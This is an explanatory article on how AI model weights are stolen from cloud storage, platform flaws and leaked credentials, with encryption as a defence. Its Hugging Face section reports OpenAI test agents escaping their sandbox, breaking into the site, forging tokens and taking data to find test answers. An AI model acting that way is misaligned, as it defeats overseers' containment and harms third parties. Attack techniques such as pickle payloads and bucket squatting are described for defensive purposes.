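# Theft of AI model weights from cloud storage and through intercepted API responses

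## What are model weights, and where can they be copied?

A trained AI model is a set of files. These files consist almost entirely of numbers, called weights, which training adjusted in small steps until the model's output was useful. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and operations) can run the model on their own hardware without the developer's involvement. Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of these files. Because the developer keeps the originals and the service continues as before, a theft can easily go unnoticed.

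Many commercial developers keep their models' weights private and sell access to the models. A customer sends a prompt through an inference API, the interface between the customer's software and the developer's servers, and receives a response. The weights are often in rented cloud storage, and the prompts and responses cross networks that the developer does not control. Attackers can target either, but the intercepted traffic contains prompts and responses, not the weights.

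### Weights, checkpoints and file formats

PyTorch, a widely used software library for building models, stores a model's weights in a dictionary that maps the name of each layer's parameters to a tensor, which is a grid of numbers. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) prints this dictionary for a small classifier with five layers. The largest tensor has 120 rows and 400 columns, or 48,000 numbers, and the whole network has 62,006. Some of these numbers are technically biases, which the network adds rather than multiplies by, but "weights" usually refers to both.

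A language model's files hold the same kind of thing in far greater quantity. Take a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for the learned numbers), each stored in 2 bytes:

70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140,000,000,000 bytes = 140 GB

At 4 bytes per parameter, known as full precision, the same model takes 280 GB. *Optimizing inference*, a guide from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives slightly lower figures for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2: 128 GB at 2 bytes per parameter and 256 GB at 4. Frontier models are bigger, and a 2024 study of weight security by RAND, a US research organisation, put them in the terabytes.

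RAND considers the large size of weight files an advantage for defenders, because a very large transfer is easier to notice or block. But 140 GB takes just under 19 minutes to transfer over a connection that sustains one gigabit per second, and less than two minutes at ten gigabits per second. Size therefore protects a model of this class only if someone is monitoring outgoing traffic or an automatic limit restricts it.

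A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some point in training or release. Developers save checkpoints regularly so that a crash does not lose the whole run. To resume training, they also need the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Inkawhich notes that a checkpoint with this state is often two to three times the size of the model alone, which would be 280 to 420 GB for the example model. A thief who only wants to run the model can discard the optimizer state. A training run also produces many checkpoints, which gives a thief more files to target, and one from near the end may be almost as useful as the released version.

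The file format also matters because loading a model file can run an attacker's code. PyTorch's ordinary save function uses pickle, Python's built-in way of writing objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out one by one. Most of the instructions only put numbers and lists back together, but one fetches a Python function by name and another calls it with arguments from the file. Libraries need these two instructions to restore complicated objects. An attacker can use them to call the function that runs operating-system commands, so that a command runs as soon as the victim loads the model. Kerr and Warsaw warn in *pickle*, the module's official documentation, that malicious data can "execute arbitrary code during unpickling" and advise against loading anything from an untrusted source.

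This mainly endangers people who load a stranger's model, but it also matters for theft, because code running on a machine that holds other models may be able to read them or the passwords that give access to them. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) lists credential theft among the payloads that researchers have found in malicious models on Hugging Face, along with reverse shells, which give the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. Since late 2024, PyTorch has by default used a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions, though some libraries switch it off. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model that this loader refuses.

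Some new models still use pickle. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues had reported 44.9% for March 2025, but their sample included repositories of any age, so the difference does not show that pickle use collapsed. Both samples cover only popular repositories on a site that hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

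The main alternative is Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed and which is now the default format on its site. A Safetensors file starts with 8 bytes that give the length of a header. The header is structured text that describes each tensor, and the raw numbers follow it. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the format was meant for sharing weights that could not execute code, and its layout has no place for instructions. EleutherAI reported in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that an outside audit found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. Anyone who obtains a copy of an ordinary Safetensors file can still read the weights, just as they could with a pickle file.

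### From the training cluster to the user

Suppose a company trains the 70-billion-parameter model and offers it through an API. The weights are created on a training cluster, a large group of machines with graphics processors (GPUs), and sit unencrypted in the GPUs' memory. The training program can read them, and so can any other code that runs with the same privileges, the engineers allowed to log in to the machines, and the administrators. If the company rents the cluster, the cloud provider controls the hardware. Companies try to limit who has access. OpenAI built a tool called AccessManager for its research cluster, which gives researchers and developers only the access their work requires and only for a limited time, as Maginative reported in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

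The training program regularly writes checkpoints to a bucket, a named container in a cloud provider's storage service. Files in a bucket are called objects, and the provider uses permissions to control who can do what with them. In Google's system, a permission allows one kind of action, such as reading an object, and a role is a set of permissions. The customer grants roles to "principals", which can be individual users, groups or, according to Google Cloud, the public as a whole. A single grant can therefore open a bucket to everyone on the internet, which is useful for website images but would expose model weights.

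Software also needs access to the bucket, and since no person is there to type a password, it uses a service account, which is an identity with its own permissions. The training program might have a service account that can write to the bucket, and the servers that run the finished model might have another that can read from it. Anyone who obtains a service account's credentials can do whatever that account can do. At this stage, the weights are therefore accessible to every person and program with permission to read the bucket, and to anyone who can impersonate one of them.

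A finished model usually gets an entry in a model registry, a catalogue of versions that records which one is fit for release and where its files are. Some registries only point to the bucket, and others keep their own copy. The teams that test and adapt the model have read access, as do the automated jobs that deploy it. Because registries are meant to make models easy to fetch, they tend to give more people and systems access to the weights. Hugging Face's site serves the same purpose publicly. According to its *Loading models*, one function call downloads a model's weights and configuration.

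From there the weights go to the inference servers, the machines that answer customers. A GPU with 80 GB of memory cannot hold 140 GB of weights, so each running copy of the model needs at least two GPUs, and a busy service runs many copies. Even if the file in the bucket was encrypted, the weights are normally unencrypted while the processors work on them, so the serving software, the administrators and any intruder with sufficient privileges can read them. The owner cannot simply take these machines offline. OpenAI says models must be accessible online to be useful, whether for a service or for research, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. RAND sees more room for protection, since most uses of a model do not require free read access to all of its weights. A company can let its servers compute with the weights while giving its staff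 only interfaces that make copying difficult.

Finally, the server turns a prompt into text and sends it back as an API response. TLS, the standard protocol for encrypting network traffic, protects the response in transit. The text can be read by the user, the user's software, the developer's server, and any machine in between where a TLS connection ends, such as a company's security proxy or the equipment that spreads requests over many servers.

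### Copying the file and reading the traffic

An ordinary text response contains words the model generated, not the model's weights. A 500-word response is about 3 kilobytes, while the model is 140 GB. Someone who intercepts the response gets the answer, and the prompt if they intercepted that too. This can seriously harm the customer if the conversation is confidential, but it does not let the interceptor run the model. Someone who collects a large number of responses can infer some things about the model, which is known as model extraction.

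A model download may use the same network and protocol as an API response containing the model's answers, but the download contains the weights themselves. When a server fetches the file from a bucket or an engineer pulls it from a registry, anyone who reads the whole transfer has stolen the model. Reports of "intercepted AI traffic" can refer to either kind of transfer, so the first thing to establish is whether the traffic carried answers or weight files.

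An attacker can copy model weights from storage without intercepting anything. The attacker needs a permission, a credential or a flaw that gets around both, and can then request the file from the storage service as a legitimate user would.

### Keys, certificates and authenticated encryption

Defences against both kinds of attack rely on the same few ideas, including encryption, which makes data look random to anyone without the key. In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. AES, the usual method, is fast enough for files of hundreds of gigabytes, and its longest key is 32 bytes. An owner who encrypts a model therefore has to guard a very small key instead of a very large file, which is an improvement only if the key is stored separately from the model.

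Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the private key can decrypt it. The owner can also sign data with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. These operations are slow, so in practice two computers use them to set up a shared symmetric key, then encrypt the data with that key.

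A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as a web domain. It is needed because the key itself does not show whose it is. A certificate authority, an organisation that the user's software already trusts, signs the certificate. If an attacker can get that software to trust a false authority, the attacker can pose as the server.

Encrypting data does not by itself prevent someone from altering it. Authenticated encryption, commonly AES-GCM, adds a short tag computed from the encrypted data and the key. If even one bit changes in transit, the tag no longer matches and the recipient rejects the data. Tags can also be used without encryption. Kerr and Warsaw suggest one such method, HMAC, to detect tampering with pickle files. It would stop an attacker from inserting code into a stored model unnoticed, but it would not prevent copying.

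### What a thief gains and still needs

A paying customer can use a model only on its developer's terms. The developer charges for each request, can keep logs and check them for abuse, can filter prompts and answers, and can close the account. None of this applies to a thief who runs a copy. Safeguards added through training are part of the weights, so the copy includes them, but whoever holds the weights can train them further and may be able to remove those safeguards. The owner also cannot take the copy back. RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

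The thief also saves the cost of development. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding data and research. It lists only two things that a thief would still need.

A thief needs hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes, about four for every three words). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are from 2024 and prices have changed since, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters. Two rented GPUs with 80 GB each can load the example model, with little memory to spare. A larger model needs about thirteen of these GPUs per terabyte. The need for hardware will deter a casual thief but not a well-funded one.

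The thief also needs the architecture. In Inkawhich's instructions, the programmer has to build the model in code before PyTorch can load the weights into it. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many researchers and engineers have to know, and any of them could leave with it memorized. RAND adds that a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights, and the file formats make this plausible. A code example in Hugging Face's *Safetensors* documentation reads a model's vocabulary size and the width of its internal representation from the shape of one tensor. Shapes do not reveal every detail, such as which mathematical function the model applies between layers, but they narrow the options a great deal, and a configuration file with the rest may well be stored in the same bucket.

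Theft is not a concern for models whose weights the developer has published, as Meta did with Llama 2. RAND excludes these models from its study because there is no value in securing particular copies of something anyone can download. Tampering is still a danger to their users. If a company trains an open model further on its own data, it produces new weights, which it can keep private and which a thief could copy.

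## How do leaked links and stolen credentials expose stored models?

Anyone can download a model file from cloud storage if its owner has made it public. Otherwise, the request must carry a credential, such as a key or a signed link, and the storage service checks that the credential is genuine and gives permission to read the file. This check does not establish who is holding the credential or whether the owner meant to grant so much access.

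Weights are exposed if an unauthorized person could download them, but they are stolen only if such a person does. The main evidence of theft is usually an access log, which records which account read which file and when. Some storage services keep these logs only if the customer turns them on, so an owner who discovers an old exposure may be unable to find out whether anyone downloaded the weights.

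### Public buckets and over-broad links

The simplest exposure is a bucket that its owner has opened to everyone, often on purpose. When a private file ends up in the same bucket, the public can read that too, because the access rule covers the whole bucket. If the file contains passwords or keys, a stranger who finds it may also be able to get into buckets that the owner never opened.

A sharing link can do similar damage even when the storage settings look private. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, lets customers create links that carry a shared access signature, or SAS token. The customer chooses which files the link covers, what its holder may do with them, and when it expires. The customer's browser signs these choices with the storage account's master key. When someone opens the link, Azure checks that the signature is genuine and that the request falls within the signed choices, so anyone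 who has the link can use the access it grants.

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI research division put such a link in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that other researchers could download its image-recognition models. The link mistakenly gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a report by Wiz, the cloud security company that discovered the exposure. The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

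The link was due to expire on 5 October 2021. A day later, someone at Microsoft extended it to 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the link two days later, almost three years after first publishing it.

The exposure lasted so long partly because administrators had no list of links to check. The browser signs links of this type, so Azure keeps no record of them. Microsoft had a scanner that searched its public code for such links. Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that the scanner had found this one, but that the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. The company said there was no vulnerability in Azure Storage or the SAS feature.

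Microsoft was giving away the models behind the link, and neither company lists private models among the other contents. No secret weights are therefore known to have been exposed, although a private model anywhere in that account would have been just as easy to download. The link also let anyone who had it overwrite and delete files. Since the published models used pickle, a format that can run code on loading, an attacker could have planted malicious code in them for researchers to download.

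Neither company reports that anyone besides Wiz used the link, but neither says what the access logs showed or whether any existed. Wiz notes that Azure customers have to turn on the relevant logs for each storage account and pay extra for them. Microsoft concluded that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. The backups contained passwords and keys, so the conclusion about internal services depends on whether any of those credentials still worked, which Microsoft does not discuss.

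Microsoft now advises customers to limit each link to the files its recipient needs and to make it expire within an hour. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything a company shares with outsiders, so that an overly broad link exposes only files meant for them. Separate accounts look like the stronger protection for weights. A one-hour limit stops someone who finds an old link in a repository, but someone with a working link and a fast connection could still download a large model before it expires.

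### Keys left in code

Programmers sometimes write the key for a private bucket directly into their code or a settings file, and publishing the code then exposes the key. Deleting the line afterwards does not remove the key from GitHub, which keeps earlier versions of a file. The key works until it expires or its owner cancels it.

When a stranger uses a stolen key, the request passes the permission check and the log records a read by the company's own account. An unfamiliar network address or an unusual volume of requests may reveal the theft, but only if someone is looking for them.

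Wiz searched GitHub for secrets left there by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. It checked the companies' current code, older versions, deleted copies and their employees' personal projects. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found verified leaks at 65% of the companies with a presence on GitHub. Press accounts such as SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) gave this as the share of all companies on the list, which includes a few with no GitHub presence.

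The figure covers every kind of secret, many of which would not give access to a model. One key belonging to LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, gave access to the company's monitoring platform and a list of its members. Wiz sells software that detects leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The survey shows that well-funded AI companies often lose control of credentials, but not how often those credentials give access to weights.

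In one case, Wiz found a Hugging Face access token in a deleted copy of a company's code, and the token gave access to about 1,000 private models. The company did not allow Wiz to name it. Wiz does not describe the models, which may have ranged from valuable products to abandoned experiments, and it does not report that anyone copied them.

Other keys belonging to employees of the same company were for Weights & Biases, a service developers use to track training runs. Those keys exposed the training data for many private models.

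A leaked key can stay usable even after an outsider finds it and tries to warn its owner. Almost half of Wiz's warnings about leaks either failed to reach the company or got no reply, and many companies had no official channel for receiving them.

### From a public bucket to administrator rights

On 28 November 2025, an intruder used a leaked key to gain administrator access to an Amazon cloud customer's account in eight minutes. The security company Sysdig observed the attack, and Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstructed it in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. The victim had left several storage buckets open to the public, containing working access keys and documents for an AI model to consult when answering questions. The intruder had been looking for buckets with names typical of AI tools, and these had such names.

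The keys belonged to an account that the victim had probably created to automate some of its AI work. The account could view resources across much of the victim's cloud environment. It was not an administrator, but it could change the code of an existing small program that ran with administrator rights. The intruder rewrote that program to issue a new key for an administrator's account. It took the intruder eight minutes to get from the stolen credentials to the new key.

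Amazon's permission checks blocked some requests, and the intruder failed to get into several roles whose names suggested administrator rights. The attack needed no flaw in Amazon's software, because the victim's own settings allowed every step that succeeded: the public could read the buckets, the account could edit the program, and the program could create keys.

The intruder then used 19 identities in the victim's environment and changed network addresses with each request, which made the activity harder to trace to one source. Brucato and Clark suspect that a language model wrote much of the attack code and made some of the decisions, because the work was fast and the intruder seems to have made up account numbers.

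With administrator rights, the intruder could probably have read any model stored in the account. Brucato and Clark report that the intruder checked the account for custom models and collected passwords, source code, logs and internal data from storage buckets. They do not list model weights among the stolen material or say whether the victim had models of its own.

One of the intruder's scripts included a step to download a model checkpoint from a bucket, but this is poor evidence that the checkpoint existed. The script would have continued if the file was missing, and it also referred to a code repository that does not exist, which Brucato and Clark take as a sign that a language model invented the repository.

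### LLMjacking

The same intruder immediately used the victim's paid access to AI models. In this kind of attack, someone takes over a cloud account and uses it to run large language models at the account holder's expense. Sysdig calls this LLMjacking and says it first identified the practice in May 2024.

In the November attack, the intruder turned to Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers models from several developers. The intruder checked whether the victim was logging its use of models, found that it was not, and then ran nine models from five companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Brucato and Clark had seen the same check in earlier LLMjacking attacks.

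LLMjacking gives the attacker the models' answers, but the weights stay with the provider. The choice of models suggests that the attackers weren't after the weights, since anyone could already download DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for free. Running these models takes expensive hardware, and the victim's account gave the attackers access to Amazon's. The victim can end this access by cancelling the stolen keys.

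The intruder also tried five times to rent a very powerful machine from Amazon, but none was available. The intruder then started a smaller one with eight GPUs, at $32.77 an hour or about $23,600 a month, and shut it down after five minutes. Brucato and Clark could not tell whether the intruder meant to train a model or resell the computing power. The machine had 320 GB of GPU memory, more than enough to run a 140 GB model, so an intruder who found weights in an account like this one could also run them there at the victim's expense.

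Another file contained a plan for a hidden program that would give new Bedrock credentials to anyone who visited a web address. The intruder lost access before deploying it. The plan suggests that the intruder wanted lasting access to the models, and perhaps to share it with others.

### Breaches of a service that hosts models

A company that keeps its models on an outside platform also depends on that platform's security. Marking a model as private keeps other users out, but the platform's own systems may still need to read the files to process or display them. An attacker who takes over one of those systems can make requests under the platform's identity, and the customer's settings will not stop them.

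Hugging Face has disclosed two serious breaches. The first, in 2024, affected Spaces, the part of the site where users publish AI applications. Gülen (2024) reported in *It’s official, HuggingFace was hacked* that the intruders gained access to users' authentication secrets. An intruder may be able to use these credentials to reach model weights stored elsewhere.

The second breach, in July 2026, went much deeper. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure, but Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models were running as agents, meaning they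 could use software tools and take many steps without human direction. They escaped from the test environment and looked for the answers to the test, which they guessed might be on Hugging Face.

The agents started with access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They then uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software, causing its servers to reveal internal credentials and later to run the agents' own code. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the units that process datasets and gained administrator-level access to other parts of the company's systems. Once they could run code, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

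In one instance, the agents obtained the secret material that Hugging Face uses to sign access tokens and used it to forge a token. With that token, they downloaded a private 731 MB file from a user's account. The user's privacy setting didn't protect the file because the forged token had a valid signature.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes what the agents took from Hugging Face:

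- four private code repositories belonging to the company
- credentials for its internal systems, including its private network and cloud accounts
- rows from private datasets
- private archives of material from CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tests, including the 731 MB file

OpenAI's account of the intrusion mentions no theft of model files. When Hugging Face issued its first statement, it was still working out whether the breach had affected customer data. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, according to which "the only customer content accessed was five datasets", whose names and files suggested a connection to the hacking tests. Hugging Face added that the intrusion had affected no customer-facing models.

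According to both companies, the agents did not take customers' private models. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 events recorded on its own systems, while OpenAI could examine what its agents had done, and both found that the agents had gone after test material. Some doubt remains because such an investigation can only find what the records captured, and both companies had an interest in showing that the damage was limited.

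The agents could probably have reached some private model weights. A token that opened a private dataset in a user's account might well have opened a private model there too, and the agents held many other internal credentials. They had little reason to download weights because they wanted the answers to a test, but a thief looking for models would have had a strong reason to use the same access.

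## How can flaws in a cloud platform expose a customer's model?

A customer can keep every credential secret and every bucket private and still have a model stolen, because the cloud provider's software decides where uploaded files go and which service accounts can read them. Until spring 2026, a flaw in the upload software for Vertex AI, Google's platform for training models and running them for users, could send a customer's model to a stranger's bucket. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) explained how this could happen on 16 June, two months after Google finished fixing the flaw. Hadad works for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

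### How the upload reached the wrong bucket

Developers usually control Vertex AI through a software library from Google. When a developer uploads a model, the library copies its files to a staging bucket, a temporary holding place in cloud storage, and then adds the model to Vertex AI's registry. A service account that Google manages reads the files from the bucket so that the platform can run the model.

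Developers can choose the staging bucket themselves. If they did not, the library built a name from the customer's project ID, the words "vertex-staging" and the data centre's region. A project is the unit in which Google Cloud groups a customer's resources, and its ID is often public, so an outsider could often predict the bucket's name.

Permissions normally protect a bucket's files even from someone who knows the bucket's name. But bucket names on Google Cloud are unique across all customers, so an attacker who knew the name that the victim's software was going to use could create a bucket under that name first, a technique known as bucket squatting.

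The library checked whether a bucket with the expected name existed and created one if it did not, but it never checked who owned an existing bucket. An attacker could create the bucket first in their own project and set its permissions so that any Google Cloud user could add and read files. When the victim later uploaded a model as usual, the library copied it into the attacker's bucket.

The upload alone disclosed the model, because a bucket's owner can read everything in it. Hadad concentrates on what the attacker could do next, but someone who wanted just the weights could have only copied the file, and the victim's model would still have deployed and worked normally. With the permissions Hadad used, any other Google Cloud user who knew the bucket's name could also have read the model.

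The attack worked only if the victim had not specified a staging bucket and did not yet have the default one in that region. This exposed customers who were new to Vertex AI in the region and relied on the library's defaults. Anyone who had already uploaded a model there in the same way owned the default bucket, so the attack would fail. Companies with valuable models have often used their platform for some time, so many of them were probably not vulnerable, at least in regions they already used.

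### From one model to the others

The attacker could also replace the uploaded file before Google's service read it. Hadad tested this with a small program that starts automatically whenever a file arrives in the attacker's bucket, and measured how long each step took:

| Time after upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | The attacker's program detects the model |
| 1.4 seconds | The program replaces it with a malicious file |
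| 2.5 seconds | Google's service reads the malicious file |

The program finished with about a second to spare, but the test model was only 601 bytes, and the program downloaded the original before replacing it. Downloading a 140 GB model would take almost two minutes at ten gigabits per second, so an attacker would have to replace a model that large without downloading it first.

When the victim deployed the model, Google's server loaded the malicious file. The file used a pickle-based format, so loading it ran the attacker's code. That code requested the credentials of the server's service account and sent them to the attacker. The victim saw no sign that the model had changed.

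The stolen credentials belonged to an account in a tenant project, which Google owns and uses to run its service for customers. Hadad could use them to read the storage buckets of other models deployed in the same tenant project, and found a complete model with its trained weights. An attacker could therefore start with one upload, perhaps of an unimportant test model, and then steal models that the victim had deployed earlier.

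Hadad did this in a test environment and does not report reading another customer's weights. The stolen credentials also revealed the names of the victim's databases and tables, who had access to them, and details of Google's internal systems. An intruder could use this information to plan further attacks.

### Google's two fixes

Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google gave it top priority four days later. On 31 March, Google released version 1.144.0 of the library, which adds a random identifier to the default bucket name so that an attacker cannot predict it. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, also checks that the bucket belongs to the customer's project, which protects the upload even if someone learns the random name, for example from a log.

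The library runs on customers' machines, so Google's fixes protect only customers who install them. The Hacker News advised customers to check the version everywhere they use the library, including notebooks, automated jobs and training pipelines. A company could easily update its main service and forget an old training script. Unit 42 found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, the latest when it ran its tests, but Hadad does not say which earlier versions had it.

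Hadad also recommends that customers specify their own staging bucket, which avoids the default. That advice may still be useful after the update. An independent listing of a newer flaw recommends either specifying a bucket or updating to version 1.165.1, according to *Что изменилось в Model.upload() в Google Cloud*, a Russian-language article on electrikman.ru. The article reports finding no notice from Google that confirmed the listing, so the listing may be wrong.

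### The earlier flaw, CVE-2026-2473

Some reports confuse the upload flaw with CVE-2026-2473, an earlier flaw in Vertex AI Experiments. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The two are easy to confuse because both involved predictable bucket names and could let an outsider steal models or run code. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-2473* describes Unit 42's upload attack but gives it the earlier flaw's number. The Hacker News noted that neither Unit 42 nor Google's security bulletins had listed a CVE number for the upload flaw.

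Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* state that the earlier flaw affected versions from 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0, and that customers need to do nothing about it. A customer who looked up the wrong number might conclude that the upload flaw required no action either, and remain exposed. Unit 42 found the upload flaw in versions released after the earlier one had been fixed, and customers had to update again.

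The earlier flaw was public from 20 February 2026, two weeks before Unit 42 reported the upload flaw to Google. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) credits its discovery to Omer Amiad and rates its severity at 7.7 out of 10. Google had therefore dealt with one predictable bucket name in Vertex AI while another remained. Hadad used a language model to search the library's code for such patterns, as attackers can also do, and reports that work that once took days now goes much faster.

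### Did anyone use these flaws?

Unit 42 said it had seen no exploitation of the upload flaw, according to The Hacker News. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation of the earlier flaw three days after that flaw became public, according to an assessment included in GCVE.

Hadad's test proves that an attacker could have stolen weights through an ordinary upload in the versions tested, but it doesn't show how often this happened. Unit 42 cannot see every Google Cloud project, and an attack would have left little for the victim to find. The upload would have appeared to succeed, and any access log for the squatted bucket would have belonged to the attacker.

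Google is better placed to investigate because it knows who owns every bucket. It could look for buckets that have one customer's default name but belong to another customer. Hadad does not report that Google did this. As a more limited check, Daily Security Review advises customers who uploaded models with an older version to look for buckets that match their default name in projects they do not own. A match would suggest that someone had prepared an attack, but the customer would still need to find out whether a model was uploaded to that bucket.

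### Platform accounts with too much access

The upload attack spread to other models because the server's account could read more than the one model it was running. Unit 42 had already found excessive permissions in two places in Vertex AI.

The first flaw was in custom training jobs, in which customers run their own code on Google's machines. *ModeLeak* describes how Unit 42 researchers started such a job and looked up the account it ran under. The account could create storage buckets in the customer's project, read, write to or delete any bucket there, and read all of the project's database tables. The researchers needed only permission to create a custom job.

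This matters most when many people work in the same project. A company might let a junior researcher launch training jobs but not open the bucket that holds its best model. The researcher, or an intruder who had taken over the researcher's account, could get around that restriction by writing a job that read the model from the bucket and sent it elsewhere. The storage log would show a read by Google's service account, which routinely reads files.

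The second problem involved deployed models. The researchers altered a model so that it gave them a command line on the server that ran it, then deployed it in their test project. A company could deploy such a model by accident if it downloaded one from a public site. The server's account had read-only access, but this was enough to copy all the other models deployed from the project, including some that other teams had created.

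When a customer deploys a model, the platform makes further copies of the weights. Some of these copies were in buckets in Google's tenant project. The customer does not manage the permissions on the copies, so even a company that fully restricts access to its own bucket depends on Google to protect them.

The researchers also found adapters there, which are the extra weights a customer creates by training a large language model further on its own data. Google had disabled the export button for such models on its website, but the server's account could read the adapter files directly. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained for, so if only Google has that base model, a thief could not simply run the stolen adapter elsewhere. However, Unit 42 warns that the adapter's weights may reveal sensitive information about the customer's data.

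Google fixed both problems, according to Unit 42. But in 2026 Hadad obtained the credentials of a server account with the same name as the one in this earlier research, and could again read other deployed models. Neither publication explains how Google changed the account's permissions, so it is unclear whether the first fix was too narrow or a later change undid it. The two fixes for the upload flaw concern the bucket's name and owner, so they would not stop a malicious model that reached the server in another way.

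Unit 42 found similar excess permissions in Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents. A malicious agent could obtain the credentials of its default service account and use them to read the customer's cloud storage. Google responded by clarifying in its documentation how the platform uses service accounts, according to NCNONLINE's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Identifies Security Risks in Google Cloud*. Customers can replace the default account with one that has only the permissions the agent needs, but only if they know the default is too broad.

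### Hijacked and abandoned names

In bucket squatting, the attacker must claim a bucket name before its intended owner does. An attacker may also be able to take over a name already in use, which Unit 42's *The Global Namespace Risk*, published on 22 June 2026, calls bucket hijacking.

Many companies automatically copy new files or logs to a storage bucket that the transfer identifies by name. If an intruder deletes that bucket and immediately creates another with the same name in their own account, the transfer continues and the new files go to the intruder. Researchers demonstrated this with three Google Cloud services and two Amazon services.

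The tests involved logs, messages and ordinary files, not model weights. But one of the Google services and one of the Amazon services copy files between buckets, and a company could use either to back up its checkpoints. If an intruder hijacked the backup bucket, they would receive every new checkpoint.

Hijacking requires permission to delete the original bucket, so an intruder must already have access to the account. It is useful to an intruder who can delete files but not read them, or who expects to lose access soon and wants to keep receiving new data. Google's standard role for storage administrators lets them delete buckets but not change where several of these services send data, and hijacking gets around that limit. The deletion might alert the owner, but companies seldom look at buckets used only for backups, and the transfer's settings still appear correct afterwards.

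The attack was more limited on Microsoft's Azure, where other customers must wait several days before they can reuse a deleted storage account's name. An intruder could redirect data only between subscriptions, separate divisions of the same organisation's Azure environment. Unit 42 had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. It reports that Google has since changed how these transfers interact with their destination buckets, while Microsoft referred customers to its existing guidance on abandoned names.

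If the owner deletes a bucket but forgets about a transfer or program that still uses it, an attacker can claim the bucket's name without breaking in. Such leftover references are common. Between January and April 2024, Surana and Gamazo Sanchez, in *It's By Design*, found more than 8,000 unclaimed Azure resources that Microsoft's own public code, software packages and container images still referred to. Anyone with an Azure account could have registered the names.

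The two researchers, at the security company Trend Micro, registered a storage account called "accountname", a placeholder common in tutorials. Over four weeks it received about 54,000 requests from 2,176 network addresses. Much of this traffic came from scanners guessing folder names and looking for passwords, so the total doesn't show how many systems relied on the name. But some requests were for disk images, and more than 1,000 requests for Word documents came from Microsoft's network.

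An attacker who controls an abandoned name can respond to file requests with malicious files. One of the researchers' scenarios involved machine learning packages. Code from a malicious package might be able to read any models on the machine where it ran. Microsoft took over the names the researchers reported and removed references to them.

Amazon now offers bucket names that belong to one customer account in one region, so nobody else can claim a name after its owner deletes the bucket. Google Cloud customers can set up a security perimeter that blocks access to buckets outside it. Such a perimeter could have stopped a model upload to a squatted bucket if it covered the uploading machine. Encrypting the model before upload would have left the attacker with an unreadable file, if the key was stored elsewhere.

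## What does encrypting a stored model protect against?

Amazon and Google automatically encrypt every new file that customers put in their cloud storage. An intruder with a working credential can still download a readable model, because the storage service decrypts the file before sending it. How well encryption protects against theft depends on who holds the key and which computer decrypts the file.

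### Envelope encryption

Cloud providers usually encrypt a large file with two keys, and so do customers who encrypt their own files. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key encrypts the data key. This is envelope encryption. The master key stays in a key management service, a system that holds keys and decides who may use them. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives the steps for an owner who encrypts a file before uploading it:

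1. The owner's software generates a random data key on its own machine.
2. The software encrypts the model with the data key.
3. The key management service encrypts the data key with the master key, which is known as wrapping it.
4. The software stores the encrypted model and the wrapped data key.

To run the model, a server fetches the encrypted model and the wrapped data key, then sends the wrapped key to the key management service. If the server's account has permission to use the master key, which never leaves the service, the service unwraps the data key and returns it. The server then uses the data key to decrypt the model.

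The key service at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can generate the data key itself. It returns a readable copy for immediate use and an encrypted copy to store with the data, and keeps neither copy.

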